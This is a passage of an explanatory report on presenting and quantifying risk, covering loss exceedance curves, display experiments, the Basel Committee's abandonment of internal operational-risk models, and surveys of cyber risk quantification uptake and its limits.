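An analyst can show the three-risk firm's losses in a quantile dotplot, one of the less familiar options. It divides the distribution into equally likely parts and stacks a dot on the axis for each, so readers can count dots instead of judging areas.

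| Display | What the board would see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedance curve | The chance of exceeding any amount, next to the tolerance curve | The average is hard to find, and the axes are usually logarithmic |
| Histogram with bars $50 million wide | About 97% of years in the first bar | The bars for ruinous years are too short to see |
| Quantile dotplot with 50 dots | 31 dots at zero and the last one at about $145 million | Each dot is worth 2%, so rarer losses disappear |
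| One sentence | "We have a 1.5% chance of losing more than $100 million next year, and our limit is 1%." | It covers only one amount |
| Short table | Four amounts, each with the firm's probability and its limit | It leaves out everything between those amounts |

### What the experiments found

Ibrekk and Morgan (1987), in *Graphical communication of uncertain quantities to non-technical people*, tested nine ways of displaying an uncertain quantity on well-educated people with little or no technical background. They compared how well each display conveyed the quantity's average, its chance of exceeding a given amount, and its chance of falling between two amounts. No display was best for all three. Cumulative curves on their own badly misled some people about the average, and having once learned some statistics did not help people who were out of practice.

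A loss exceedance curve is a cumulative curve turned upside down, so readers may make the same mistake of looking for the average where the curve crosses 50%. The three-risk firm's curve starts at 38% and never crosses 50%. Its average loss of $6.4 million lies where the curve's height is about 9%, and nothing in the curve's shape shows this. Ibrekk and Morgan recommended plotting the cumulative curve directly above a probability density, with the average marked on both. Marking the average is easy and worth doing, but the second plot would help this firm less because most of it would be a spike at zero.

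People can read a curve correctly and still decide badly, so Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) measured decisions in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. They gave each of 408 American online workers one of ten displays of when a bus might arrive, and asked them up to 40 times when they would go to the stop. Participants earned coins for time spent at, say, a festival before leaving for the stop and for time at their destination, and lost coins for waiting at the stop. After each choice, a random draw determined when the bus came, and participants saw the result. Their coins became a cash bonus. The researchers scored each choice by its average payoff as a share of the best possible.

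By the last round, people who saw a 50-dot plot made choices worth 97% of the best possible. That was five percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time (95% interval: two to eight points), and their choices were also more consistent. Cumulative curves, which showed the chance that the bus would come at a given time or later, did nearly as well. This is encouraging for loss exceedance curves, which have the same form.

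Sentences stating the probability that the bus would arrive at or after a certain time had uneven results. With a probability of 60% or 99%, people did almost as well as with a 20-dot plot, but with 85% they did little better than people given no information about uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues think that readers cannot easily adapt one quoted probability to a new situation with different costs. A board that has already drawn a tolerance curve has less of this problem, because it has chosen the loss amounts it cares about and the analyst can quote the probability for each.

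*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments on heat maps, in which 2,699 British adults answered questions about imaginary flood risks. The first experiment had 1,426 participants and included 18 questions that required comparing risks. The average score on those questions was 7.6 for people shown a standard matrix, 7.2 for a matrix with square cells, 7.8 for a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, and 7.2 for a paragraph of text. Only the matrix with growing cells beat the text by a statistically significant margin, and the advantage was small.

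The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels. Each step on the scales meant a fivefold increase, and the researchers told everyone this. People who saw the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.4 out of 18, while those who saw 1 to 5 averaged 7.6. The advantage remained when the researchers left out questions that people could answer by reading the new labels off the axis. The results show that ordinary readers forget how large each step on a scale is unless the labels include that information. Neither experiment tested an exceedance curve, so we can't tell from them whether a curve would have worked better than the matrix.

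### From bus stops to rare losses

The bus riders had advantages that a board lacks. They dealt with common outcomes measured in minutes, saw the result of every choice, and chose better with practice. A board that looked at a loss curve every quarter would need ten years to get as many rounds, and a loss with a 1% yearly probability has only about a 10% chance of occurring in that time. An analyst could partly make up for this by showing directors random simulated years one after another, but they would have to view about 67 of them, on average, to see one in which the three-risk firm lost over $100 million.

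Dotplots need changing before they can show such losses. One option is to plot only the worst 5% of years, which for this firm means losses above about $20 million. With 50 dots, each would represent one year in 1,000. The board would see 15 dots above $100 million, where its limit allows ten, and one dot above $500 million, where its limit allows one. The plot would hide the small breach at $500 million, but that figure is so uncertain that this matters little. Fernandes and colleagues did not test this kind of plot, and directors might forget that it leaves out the other 95% of years.

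Logarithmic axes are a more serious difficulty, and technical training does not remove it. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 56% correctly interpreted graphs with two logarithmic axes, compared with 93% for ordinary axes. Loss curves often use two logarithmic axes. The results on matrix labels suggest writing amounts in full, such as $1 million, $10 million and $100 million, rather than as powers of ten. Unevenly spaced tick marks between the labels have also helped students read logarithmic axes.

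Even with good labels, a narrow breach is hard to see on a chart. On a chart 10 centimetres tall with a logarithmic vertical axis from 0.01% to 100%, the firm's 1.5% is 4 millimetres above its 1% limit. On a linear axis from 0 to 40%, the gap would be about 1 millimetre. A short table makes the breach obvious, so it should come before the curve, which is there for directors who want to ask about other amounts.

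Evidence about executives is thinner. *How the public and professional partners make sense of information about risk*, an older British review on flooding, found very little research on communicating risk to professionals. Clark, who spent two decades promoting exceedance curves to insurers, later found that their executives and boards were still confused about what the curves represent. That is one practitioner's experience, but studies of other professionals make it believable. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which 79% of gynaecologists misjudged a patient's chance of having breast cancer when they were given screening statistics as percentages. After they learned to convert the percentages into counts of women, 87% answered correctly. A presenter can apply this by putting "15 years in 1,000" next to "1.5%".

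### Common misreadings

Most of the likely mistakes come from phrases analysts use among themselves, so better wording should prevent many of them. The figures below are for the three-risk firm.

| Misreading | Safer wording |
|---|---|
| A "1-in-100-year loss" comes once a century, so after one the firm is safe for decades | "Every year there is a 1% chance of losing more than $145 million, including the year after such a loss." |
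| The loss at the right-hand end of the curve is the worst case | "The chart stops at $500 million, but losses do not. We put the chance of a larger one at 0.13%." |
| The 1% loss is what a very bad year would cost | "The worst 1% of years start at $145 million and average about $320 million." |
| The average is a typical year | "Losses average $6.4 million a year, but about six years in ten cost nothing." |
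| The top of A's 90% interval is a maximum | "If A happens, there is a 5% chance that it costs more than $100 million." |
| "1 in 770" is a bigger risk than "1 in 67" | "1.3 years in 1,000, compared with 15 years in 1,000." |

The last mistake is common enough that Sutherland and colleagues changed their materials between experiments to give every frequency out of 500. The mistake about A's interval is one of many in which people misread a statement about uncertainty as a statement about something else. For example, Fernandes and colleagues note that when a forecast gives a range for the day's highest temperature, some people read the lower end as the night's low.

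Clark often hears insurers call the 100-year loss the "100-year event", but the two can be very different. A hurricane may be so strong that a given coast has only a 1% chance per year of seeing one like it. If it hit the part of the coast where an insurer had most of its policies, it could cost far more than the insurer's 100-year loss. Describing that loss as "the amount we have a 1% chance of losing more than next year" is clumsy, but it avoids confusing the loss with a storm.

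### Showing how uncertain the curve is

An analyst can summarise the many curves from a two-level simulation as a band. At each loss amount on the horizontal axis, the analyst shades the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the curves' heights and plots their average as the central curve.

Suppose again that one expert puts C's yearly probability at 0.5% and another at 3.5%. With two curves, the band is the space between them. At $1 million the curves almost meet, at about 24% and 26%, because C has little effect on small losses. At $100 million they are at about 0.75% and 2.25%, on either side of the 1% limit. The board would learn that the average of the two estimates exceeds the firm's limit, but that one expert's estimate is within it.

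The band makes the chart harder to read. Directors have to think about the uncertainty of a probability, and some will mistake the band for the range of possible losses, which the curve already shows. Padilla and colleagues note that displays of intervals reliably lead to errors, even among researchers. A logarithmic axis also distorts the band, since 0.75% appears further below 1.5% than 2.25% appears above it, although both are 0.75 points away. With many curves, the band's upper edge may not match any one set of parameters, because different sets can give the highest probabilities at different loss amounts.

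Admitting uncertainty can also affect how much people trust the analyst. *Presenting uncertainty in health risk assessment* (1995) tested news stories about environmental hazards in three studies of 180 to 272 people each. When an agency discussed the uncertainty in its estimates, some readers took this as a sign of honesty and others as incompetence. People also seemed to find a risk of one in a million less credible than one in a thousand, which may be a problem when presenting the far end of a loss curve.

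Words can convey some of the uncertainty that the band shows. Padilla and colleagues showed people dotplots of forecast overnight temperatures and asked them to make decisions about aid for alpaca farmers in Peru. Participants were more cautious both when the forecast was more spread out and when the forecaster expressed less confidence in it. The researchers recommend stating confidence in words beside the quantified forecast whenever possible. However, people differ widely in how they interpret such words, so "low confidence" needs a reason and preferably a number. For the three-risk firm, one line of the board's table could read: "Chance of losing over $100 million: 1.5%. Limit: 1%. Our experts disagree about C, and their figures give 0.75% and 2.25%." The shaded chart can then go in an appendix.

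## Uptake in banks and in corporate cyber security

Large banks were simulating yearly losses long before most security departments considered it. From 2006, the Basel II international banking rules allowed a bank to use its own model to calculate how much capital it needed against fraud, system failures and lawsuits. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, so a model that made extreme losses less likely left the bank more money to lend or pay out. In 2017, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets these rules, decided to stop letting banks use their own models for this calculation. Security departments are moving towards simulation, though surveys disagree about how many have got beyond scoring.

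### How banks simulated a bad year

The models covered operational risk, which the Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for operational risk* defines as the risk of loss from failures of processes, people and systems, or from outside events. The definition includes fines and legal settlements but leaves out bad strategy and damage to reputation.

Under one of Basel II's simple methods, described in IFLR's *PRIMER*, a bank multiplied its gross income from each of eight business lines by a fixed percentage between 12% and 18%. The most complex method, the advanced measurement approach (AMA), let a bank use its own model if its regulator approved, as JD Supra explains. The model had to draw on the bank's own loss records, losses at other firms, expert scenarios, and factors describing the bank's business environment and internal controls.

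The usual AMA model was the loss distribution approach. A bank sorted its losses into up to 56 groups by business line and type of event, such as external fraud or system failure. For each group it fitted distributions to the number and size of losses, then simulated many years. The capital requirement was the 99.9th percentile of the total annual loss. By this standard the three-risk firm would have to hold about $560 million in capital, nearly 90 times its expected annual loss.

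A bank had to add up the groups' 99.9th percentiles unless it could convince its regulator that it had a sound estimate of how the losses depended on one another. Assuming more independence usually lowered the total, so banks had a reason to seek approval for their own estimates.

### Why the Basel Committee gave up on the models

In March 2016 the Basel Committee (2016) proposed removing the AMA. It considered modelling operational risk for capital purposes unduly complex, and believed that the approach had produced excessive variation between banks and too little capital at some of them. In *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), the Committee wrote that the wide range of modelling practices made banks hard to compare and eroded confidence in their capital ratios.

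A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, which are its assets adjusted for risk. To include operational risk, the bank multiplies its capital requirement for that risk by 12.5 and adds the result to its risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank has €50 billion of capital and €400 billion of risk-weighted assets from other risks. If its model estimates the operational risk requirement at €4 billion, the ratio is 50/450, or 11.1%. If another model estimates it at €8 billion, the ratio is 50/500, or 10%. Investors comparing two banks could therefore mistake a difference between models for a difference in financial strength.

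As with risk A, much of the difference can come from the choice of tail. Suppose a group has 20 losses a year, of which 5% exceed €2 million, and the bank wants the amount that the year's largest loss has a 0.1% chance of exceeding. Each loss must then have about a one in 20,000 chance of exceeding that amount, but ten years of records contain only 200 losses. If the bank fits a lognormal distribution with a median of €100,000, the amount is about €120 million. If it keeps the lognormal for ordinary losses and gives the largest 5% a Pareto tail, the amount is €200 million with an exponent of 1.5 and €2 billion with an exponent of 1. The bank would have about ten losses above €2 million from which to estimate the exponent, too few to tell 1 from 1.5.

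Some of the variation must have been real, because banks carry different amounts of operational risk. But an outsider could not easily tell how much came from modelling choices, and a bank that chose a lighter-tailed loss distribution could hold less capital.

The Basel Committee's final standard, *Basel III* (2017), made the change as part of a wider effort to constrain banks' internal models. The committee said that many people had lost faith in the capital ratios banks reported at the height of the 2008 financial crisis. American negotiators also wanted to make banks easier to compare, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

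### The formula that replaced them

The new standardised approach, described in BIS's *Operational risk standardised approach* (2019), needs no simulation. A bank calculates its business indicator, a measure of income averaged over three years, and multiplies successive slices of it by fixed percentages: 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. The sum of these amounts is the business indicator component, B. A bank with an indicator of €10 billion has a B of €1.47 billion.

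The second step adjusts B for the bank's loss history. If K is 15 times the bank's average annual operational loss over the past ten years, the capital requirement is

B × ln(e − 1 + (K/B)^0.8).

If the example bank has lost an average of €98 million a year, K equals B, the logarithm equals 1 and the requirement is €1.47 billion. One extra loss of €500 million would raise the ten-year average by €50 million and the requirement by about 13%, or €0.2 billion. That loss would count for ten years. If the bank had no losses for ten years, the requirement would fall to 54% of B.

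Under this formula, better fraud controls don't lower a bank's capital requirement until its average losses fall, and protection against a once-in-50-years loss might never affect the requirement. The standard also lets national regulators fix the multiplier at 1, so that past losses have no effect. Two banks with the same business indicator then need the same capital against operational risk, however well each controls that risk.

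### National adoption by late 2026

The committee originally wanted the new approach in force by January 2022 and later postponed it to January 2023. Grant Thornton, an accounting firm, finds that national versions of the final Basel III rules differ materially, so international banks must comply with several at once. The European Union has applied the new approach to operational risk since January 2025, and the United Kingdom plans to follow in January 2027. Both have fixed the multiplier at 1.

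The largest American banks still calculate their capital requirements in two ways, one of which relies on internal models. On 19 March 2026, three US regulators proposed replacing the two calculations with one. The change would apply to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). The accounting firm Forvis Mazars says the proposal would remove the advanced approaches entirely and standardise the calculation for operational risk, but keep some models for market risk. A 2023 proposal would have applied to banks with as little as $100 billion in assets (Simpson Thacher, 2026). The new one would also require less capital for activities with a record of low operational losses, such as investment management.

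Bautzer and Wilkes (2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*) point out that the regulators set no deadline, which makes it hard for banks' risk teams to get funding for the work. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the central bank to finalise the rules before the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters).

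### Setting capital and choosing safeguards

The failure of the AMA is stronger evidence against using simulation to set capital than against using it to choose safeguards. A capital rule has to produce comparable figures for banks that use different data and all want a low number. A firm choosing between safeguards only needs to treat its own options consistently. Its analysts may also be biased, but often towards high estimates of losses, which help a security chief argue for a larger budget.

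Some errors also matter less in a comparison. If an analyst doubles the probability of C by mistake, a safeguard that halves that probability will still look better than one of the same price that cuts it by a third. But the error could lead the firm to buy a safeguard that isn't worth its cost, or distort a choice between protecting against C and protecting against A.

The banks' experience is most relevant to the far end of the curve. AMA capital depended on one point, the loss with a 0.1% yearly probability, and the three-risk firm uses the same probability for its limit on losses over $500 million. The firm probably has fewer loss records than a large bank, and no regulator reviews its model. If banks with specialist modelling teams could not produce figures at that level that their regulators trusted, the firm should not rely heavily on its own. It can check its estimate for losses over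 $1 million sooner, because it accepts such losses in up to 30% of years and could discover a bad error within a decade or so.

The committee chose the formula largely for simplicity and comparability, and it expected little change in capital at most banks. The withdrawal of the models therefore does not show that the formula predicts losses better than they did. Some practitioners hoped that modelling would improve once it no longer determined capital. One of them, in the trade publication Risk.net's article *Revised SMA could allow banks to ignore past op risk losses*, looked forward to moving staff from the AMA to models that explain risk better. Another expected national regulators, especially in the EU, to keep asking for modelled figures when they review individual banks.

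### How many companies quantify cyber risk

No rule ever required companies in general to model cyber risk in this way, so the evidence on uptake comes from surveys, and the answers depend heavily on what counts as quantification. *Benchmarking Cyber-Risk Quantification* (2022), by the advisory company Gartner, records a 2021 survey of 51 security leaders who had already adopted it. The FAIR Institute's *Gartner Survey Finds Widespread Planning, Adoption of Cyber Risk Quantification* reports that 80% used ordinal scales, 55% used explicit probabilities and estimates of impact, 20% used statistical modelling and 4% used machine learning. Most of these adopters were therefore using the kind of scores that go into a heat map. Jack Jones, who created FAIR, does not accept such scores as quantification. A loss curve requires statistical modelling, which only about ten of the 51 used.

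Companies' plans to quantify cyber risk are also a poor guide to what they later do. In PwC's 2021 survey, 17% of cyber managers had quantified their risks, 60% were starting to and another 17% planned to. Help Net Security's *The benefits of cyber risk quantification in the modern cybersecurity landscape* covers a survey by the training organisation SANS and Kovrr, a company that sells quantification. More than 75% of the security professionals surveyed used quantification or planned to within 18 months. Yet in the FAIR Institute's *2025 State of Cyber Risk Management*, only 31% of respondents relied mainly on a quantitative approach.

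The most detailed recent figures come from the FAIR Institute's *2026 State of Cyber Risk Management Report* (2026), a survey of 400 practitioners in April 2026. It found that 27% of their organisations used FAIR, the model that splits cyber risk into frequency and size, and another 31% planned to. Boards used cyber risk information in 63% of the organisations. Almost all (97%) had defined their risk appetite and tolerance, and 89% had board approval for them.

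These figures probably overstate what a typical company does. The institute recruited respondents from an online panel and accepted only people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Nearly half worked for organisations with annual revenue of $5 billion or more. The institute excluded anyone whose employer had no cyber risk management, who could not identify the purpose of a risk assessment, or who had no part in buying technology. One sponsor, GuidePoint Security, advises companies on security. The other, SAFE, sells quantification software and founded the institute. Both benefit if readers believe their own competitors are adopting FAIR, though this doesn't make the answers false. The institute warned in its 2025 edition that its respondents were more advanced than the general population.

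Companies can also define a tolerance without drawing a tolerance curve. In 2025, 99% of respondents had defined a tolerance but only 31% took a mainly quantitative approach, so at least 68% had a tolerance but no such approach to compare it with. The 2026 figures imply that at least about a quarter of boards had approved a tolerance but did not use cyber risk information. Those boards would probably not know when their company had exceeded that tolerance.

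### Comparing 2025 with 2026

The share of respondents who used FAIR or planned to use it rose from 46% to 58%, which the institute presents as a surge. Most of the increase was in planned use. Actual use rose by three percentage points, which could easily be chance with about 400 respondents each year.

| Share of respondents | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use FAIR | 24% | 27% |
| Plan to use FAIR | 22% | 31% |
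| Board uses cyber risk information | 45% | 63% |
| Chief information security officer uses it | 92% | 79% |
| Rate their own programme's maturity as very high | 43% | 11% |
| Rely mainly on specialised cyber risk software | 56% | 23% |
| Have mostly or fully automated their systems | 72% | 64% |
| Use AI for cyber risk management | 48% | 37% |

The jump in boards' use of risk information is too large to be chance, but several other changes are unlikely to be real trends. Companies seldom abandon specialised software this quickly, and it would be strange for security chiefs to lose interest just as their boards became interested. More likely, the two surveys reached different kinds of company. Banks, other financial firms and insurers made up 37% of respondents in 2025 and 25% in 2026, while the share of manufacturers and retailers rose from 20% to 31%. If financial firms are keener on quantification,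 this change in respondents could have hidden some growth in the use of FAIR.

Some comparisons in the 2026 edition are flawed. It contrasts the 48% who used AI in 2025 with the 80% who used it or were experimenting with it in 2026. Including those experimenting, the 2025 figure was 82%, so there was no surge. A table relating automation to business outcomes also repeats all ten percentages from the previous year's edition, which is very unlikely in a new sample.

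### What adopters got from it

Gartner (2023) reported that 62% of adopters cited soft gains, such as greater credibility and awareness of cyber risk. Only 36% had achieved practical results, such as reducing risk, saving money or influencing a decision. Gartner did not say how many adopters it had asked. If the sample was the same size as in its 2021 survey, which had 51 adopters, the 95% confidence interval around 36% would be about 24% to 50%. Gartner also predicted that by 2025 half of cyber security leaders would have tried and failed to use quantification to drive their firms' decisions. The FAIR Institute's surveys cannot be used to test this prediction, because they do not report how many firms tried and gave up.

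A later survey looks far more favourable. Between April and June 2023, Gartner questioned 227 security and technology leaders whose organisations had adopted quantification or were about to. Gartner's *Cyber Risk Quantification (CRQ)* reports that 97% of the 208 adopters had seen some benefit. Just over half said leaders had more confidence in the security team, and about as many said it had become easier to get the managers responsible for a risk to fix it.

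The second of those benefits involves action, so the 2023 result is better than the 36% alone would suggest. But respondents needed to report only one soft benefit to count among the 97%, and people who chose and paid for a method have a reason to find it useful. Neither survey compared adopters' later losses with those of similar firms, which would be much stronger evidence.

The most telling result for the case against heat maps comes from the FAIR Institute's own 2025 survey, which let respondents choose up to three outcomes that cyber risk management had most helped to achieve.

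| Outcome chosen (2025) | All respondents | Those who quantify in money | Those "very successful" with FAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater risk reduction | 40% | 41% | 54% |
| More credibility or trust for the security team | 56% | 53% | 77% |
| Better spending or easier budget justification | 58% | 59% | 65% |

Expressing risk in money made almost no difference, which the institute acknowledges, arguing that the benefit comes from using FAIR well. But the last column contains only people who called themselves very successful, and people who said the same of their heat maps would probably look better than average too. In 2026 the self-described successful FAIR users were still ahead on risk reduction, at 52% against 35%, but level on spending and slightly behind on credibility. Because each person could choose only three outcomes, the percentages show which benefits stood out, not how large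 they were.

Gartner returned to the subject in 2026 with *Innovation Insight for Cyber Risk Quantification*. The FAIR Institute's *Gartner's New CRQ Report Signals a Major Milestone*, by the institute's founder, takes the report as proof that the debate over whether cyber risk can be quantified is largely settled. He says Gartner now sees credibility in daily operations as the central problem, because an assessment has little influence if it ignores changes in the company's systems, the routes open to attackers and the performance of its defences. Gartner proposes continuously updating the model with evidence, such as tests of whether safeguards work.

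This is consistent with the low share of action-based results in the earlier survey. A loss curve that the security team updates once a year cannot help someone decide which flaw to fix this week. Continuous data would help with that decision and with estimates of how often attackers get in. Such data would add much less to an estimate of what the worst attack could cost, because scanning a network more often does not produce more examples of ruinous losses.

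### Why firms adopt it and what stops them

Companies often start quantifying cyber risk because someone outside the security team wants a figure. In Gartner's 2023 survey, the most common current or planned use was insurance or compliance reporting (53%), followed by deciding how to spend the security budget (45%) and communicating with the board or other leaders (40%). Only 14% mentioned showing the return on the security programme, although the method is well suited to that.

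Data are a persistent obstacle to quantifying cyber risk. Only 16% of the FAIR Institute's 2026 respondents regularly used loss data. Since 27% used FAIR, at least two-fifths of FAIR users did not regularly use loss data. More respondents used network logs (65%) and incident records (57%), which can show how often attacks happen but may not include what they cost. In PwC's *Smarter decisions, from boardroom to business*, 44% of business leaders named data problems as the main challenge to quantifying cyber risk well. Banks had much more loss data because the AMA required them to record their own losses and obtain data on other firms' losses. Large banks must still disclose ten years of annual losses under the new standard, whereas most companies have no similar duty to record what cyber incidents cost them.

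Experts can fill the gap, but their estimates are harder to defend. In Gartner's 2023 survey, 49% of respondents said that colleagues struggled to understand the analyses or recommendations, and 34% said that colleagues distrusted the subjective methods. Fewer cited a lack of suitable or defensible data (31%) or cost (11%). A finance executive in the survey called the work quite subjective and hard to do without knowing the company's potential costs. Calibration training addresses part of this distrust, because an expert with a record of accurate intervals can show it to sceptics. None of the surveys reports how many companies train their experts or check their estimates later.

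Staff shortages matter less than one might expect, at least in the large firms these surveys reach. Gaps in skills were mentioned by 21% of respondents in Gartner's survey and 9% in the FAIR Institute's 2025 survey. Many firms get outside help: 34% of Gartner's respondents used third-party assessment services and 26% used consultants. One executive found outsourcing much more effective than doing the work in-house, but another complained that consultants considered too few physical risks to reflect the company's actual conditions. Outside help can produce a curve quickly, but managers who did not choose its assumptions may struggle to defend them to the board.

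Tools cause other problems. In Gartner's survey, 45% of respondents had trouble defining the scope of an analysis and 42% had trouble connecting it to their other systems. In the FAIR Institute's 2026 survey, 63% ran their programmes mainly on general software for governance, risk and compliance. The institute noted in the survey's previous edition that older products of this kind do not usually offer quantification. A company whose software stores each risk as two scores and a colour has to keep a second set of records if it wants probabilities and loss amounts.

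### Disclosure rules that stop short of simulation

Regulators have added to the demand for financial estimates. The FAIR Institute's founder points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's disclosure rules and two European laws, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and the NIS2 directive. He concedes that none of them explicitly requires quantification, but argues that companies increasingly need a defensible view of how much a cyber incident could hurt them. In the institute's 2026 survey, 83% of respondents said regulatory changes had helped their cyber risk strategy.

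American rules give a listed company four business days to disclose a cyber incident once it decides the incident is material. The disclosure must include the incident's actual or reasonably likely effect on the company's finances. To decide whether an incident is material, managers need to estimate its cost quickly, which is easier if the company has already worked out loss ranges for its main risks. But the rule gives the company no reason to estimate an incident's probability, because the incident has already happened. The annual report must describe how the company manages cyber risk, and that description can include a heat map.

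DORA, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025, requires each firm to set a tolerance for technology risk. A firm can state that tolerance in words or colours, because the law does not require a probability or an amount of money. Costs above €100,000 are one of the criteria for deciding whether an incident is major enough to report. NIS2, which covers essential services such as energy, transport and health, requires senior managers to approve security measures and includes severe financial loss among the reasons to report an incident. Both laws push companies to record what incidents cost, which would improve the loss ranges in a simulation.

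## False precision and inputs that cannot be checked

About a third of respondents in Gartner's 2023 survey said that colleagues distrusted the subjective methods behind cyber risk figures. This distrust is reasonable, since nobody at the three-risk firm can check whether risk C's yearly probability is 2%. Critics make four main arguments against loss exceedance curves, and most of these arguments apply to heat maps too.

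### Guesses that look like measurements

Most inputs to a loss curve are opinions. A simulation combines them but adds no information. Its result looks like a measurement because it has decimals and a smooth curve, so directors may trust it more than they would have trusted the opinions.

*From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026), a paper on attacks against large companies, calibrates a PERT distribution to one incident, the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts. It reports an expected loss of $92.58 million from 10,000 trials, with a standard deviation of $16.87 million. Sampling alone gives that average a typical error of about $0.17 million, so the second decimal is meaningless. Relying on one incident is probably a far larger source of error.

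The usual reply is that a heat map rests on the same judgements but makes them harder to see. To place C on ELFT's grid, someone has to decide whether it is closer to a once-in-10-years event or a once-in-100-years event, which is a coarser version of the 2% guess. Krisper adds that sorting estimates into categories discards the expert's uncertainty. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks heat maps have a firmer basis. A defender of heat maps can still respond that nobody mistakes an amber square for a measurement, though that claim needs evidence.

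### Do numbers carry too much authority?

The closest test compared percentages with words rather than with heat-map colours. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser gave national security officials and paid online participants fictional proposals, such as a hostage rescue, with the risks described in either percentages or words. If numbers created false confidence, participants who read percentages should have been more willing to act and less interested in further information.

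Among 199 officials who judged a rescue, average support for it on a seven-point scale was 4.5 when probabilities were given as percentages and 5.3 when they were given in words. Average support for waiting for more information was 4.1 with percentages and 3.1 with words. In a separate group of 208 officials, the format made no clear difference to support for acting.

Part of the effect may come from how people read the words. In the rescue scenario, civilian casualties were described as "unlikely" in one version and given a 35% chance in the other. Earlier research cited by Friedman and colleagues found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, so the percentages may have made the mission look more dangerous. Both versions also included a warning that the judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. A loss curve on a board slide may have no such warning,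 and nobody in the experiment saw a simulation.

Numbers did more harm when people had to produce them. In a second experiment, officials who estimated probabilities as percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than officials who chose from seven phrases, because they gave more extreme answers. The difference was not significant among the better half of the participants. Training may help, since *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found that two minutes of it reduced overconfidence among national security officials.

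There is also evidence that coarse categories waste information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events to the midpoints of equal bands.

| Bands | Average worsening of Brier scores, all forecasters | Same, for the top 2% of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.9% | 40% |
| 3 | 12% | 236% |
| 2 | 31% | 562% |

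Rounding ordinary forecasters' probabilities to seven bands lost very little accuracy. The loss would matter more for rare events. The lowest of seven equal bands has a midpoint of about 7%, so rounding C's 2% to it would raise C's expected annual loss from $3.2 million to $11.5 million. Risk matrices usually have narrower bands for rare events, which would reduce this error. The forecasts also covered an average of only 76 days. The forecasters never used the coarse scales themselves, so the study does not directly compare forecasting in bands with forecasting in precise probabilities.

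None of this research measured losses. No published study seems to have compared the later losses of firms that use loss curves with those of similar firms that use heat maps. *Cyber Risk Assessment for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) found limited attention in the literature to what makes a risk assessment valid or reliable. Le's (2026) review of 151 works, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, found little validation of risk models against real incidents. Secrecy may be one reason. Le describes an early attempt to study security inside firms, and its main result was that the attempt failed.

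### Probabilities that nobody can verify

A firm that estimates a 1% yearly probability for an event may go many decades without seeing it, so the firm is unlikely to detect an error in the estimate from its own records.

The size of the problem follows from a short calculation. If an event has probability p each year and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still leaves a 5% chance of so quiet a record is

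p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30.

A firm therefore needs about 300 years without an event to show with 95% confidence that a yearly probability is below 1%. The three-risk firm would need 3,000 such years to confirm that it meets its 0.1% limit on the yearly probability of losing more than $500 million. Ten years without an event rule out only probabilities above 26%, according to the exact formula, which is more accurate than 3/n for so short a record.

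Years without a loss also do little to settle disagreements. Suppose the firm gives equal credence to the expert who puts the probability of C at 0.5% a year and the one who puts it at 3.5%. After ten years without C, its credence in the lower estimate should rise only from 50% to 58%. If C occurred in the first year, its credence in the higher estimate should rise to 88%, but the firm would already have suffered the loss.

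If 300 similar firms have equal and independent risks, pooling one event-free year from each provides as much evidence as 300 event-free years at one firm. A single event among them would raise the upper bound from 1% to 1.6%. But a shared software fault could hit all 300 firms in the following year, and one event-free year provides very little evidence about how likely that is.

The records must also be complete, because the bound triples if they capture only a third of events. This is a serious problem for losses caused by AI, as Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*. The insurer Allianz found that many such losses appear under cyber, product liability or directors' liability, and that most insurers cannot yet track them separately.

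Analysts can test some estimates of rare events by looking at many uses of a system together. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that harm from an AI system can be improbable in one interaction but probable over a year of use. If each interaction has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, a million interactions have a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. Three million harmless interactions would be good evidence that the rate is below one in a million, if the interactions were independent and someone would have noticed any harm.

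The objection holds for the far end of the curve, but it applies equally to a heat map's "rare" rating, and the firm still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard against C. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about the engineers who warned of danger before the space shuttle Challenger was lost. They had no large statistical trials to draw on, but doing nothing was also a choice, and someone had to decide using the rough estimates available.

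### Attackers who adapt

Unlike earthquakes, attackers look for weak points and change their plans in response to defences. An attack frequency from before a firm installed a safeguard, or an expert's probability that ignores how attackers would respond, may therefore be wrong once the safeguard is in place.

New tools can also make past frequencies out of date. *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) reports that cyber insurance prices were still falling in October despite that warning from the head of JPMorgan Chase. *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) describes the same pattern, citing the rating agency Moody's. *Coalition* (Underhill, 2026) reports an insurer's warning that AI could make email and payment fraud more frequent. Falling prices may reflect competition, and "tenfold" is one executive's judgement, but a model fitted to claims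 from before 2026 could not show how much AI has changed the risk.

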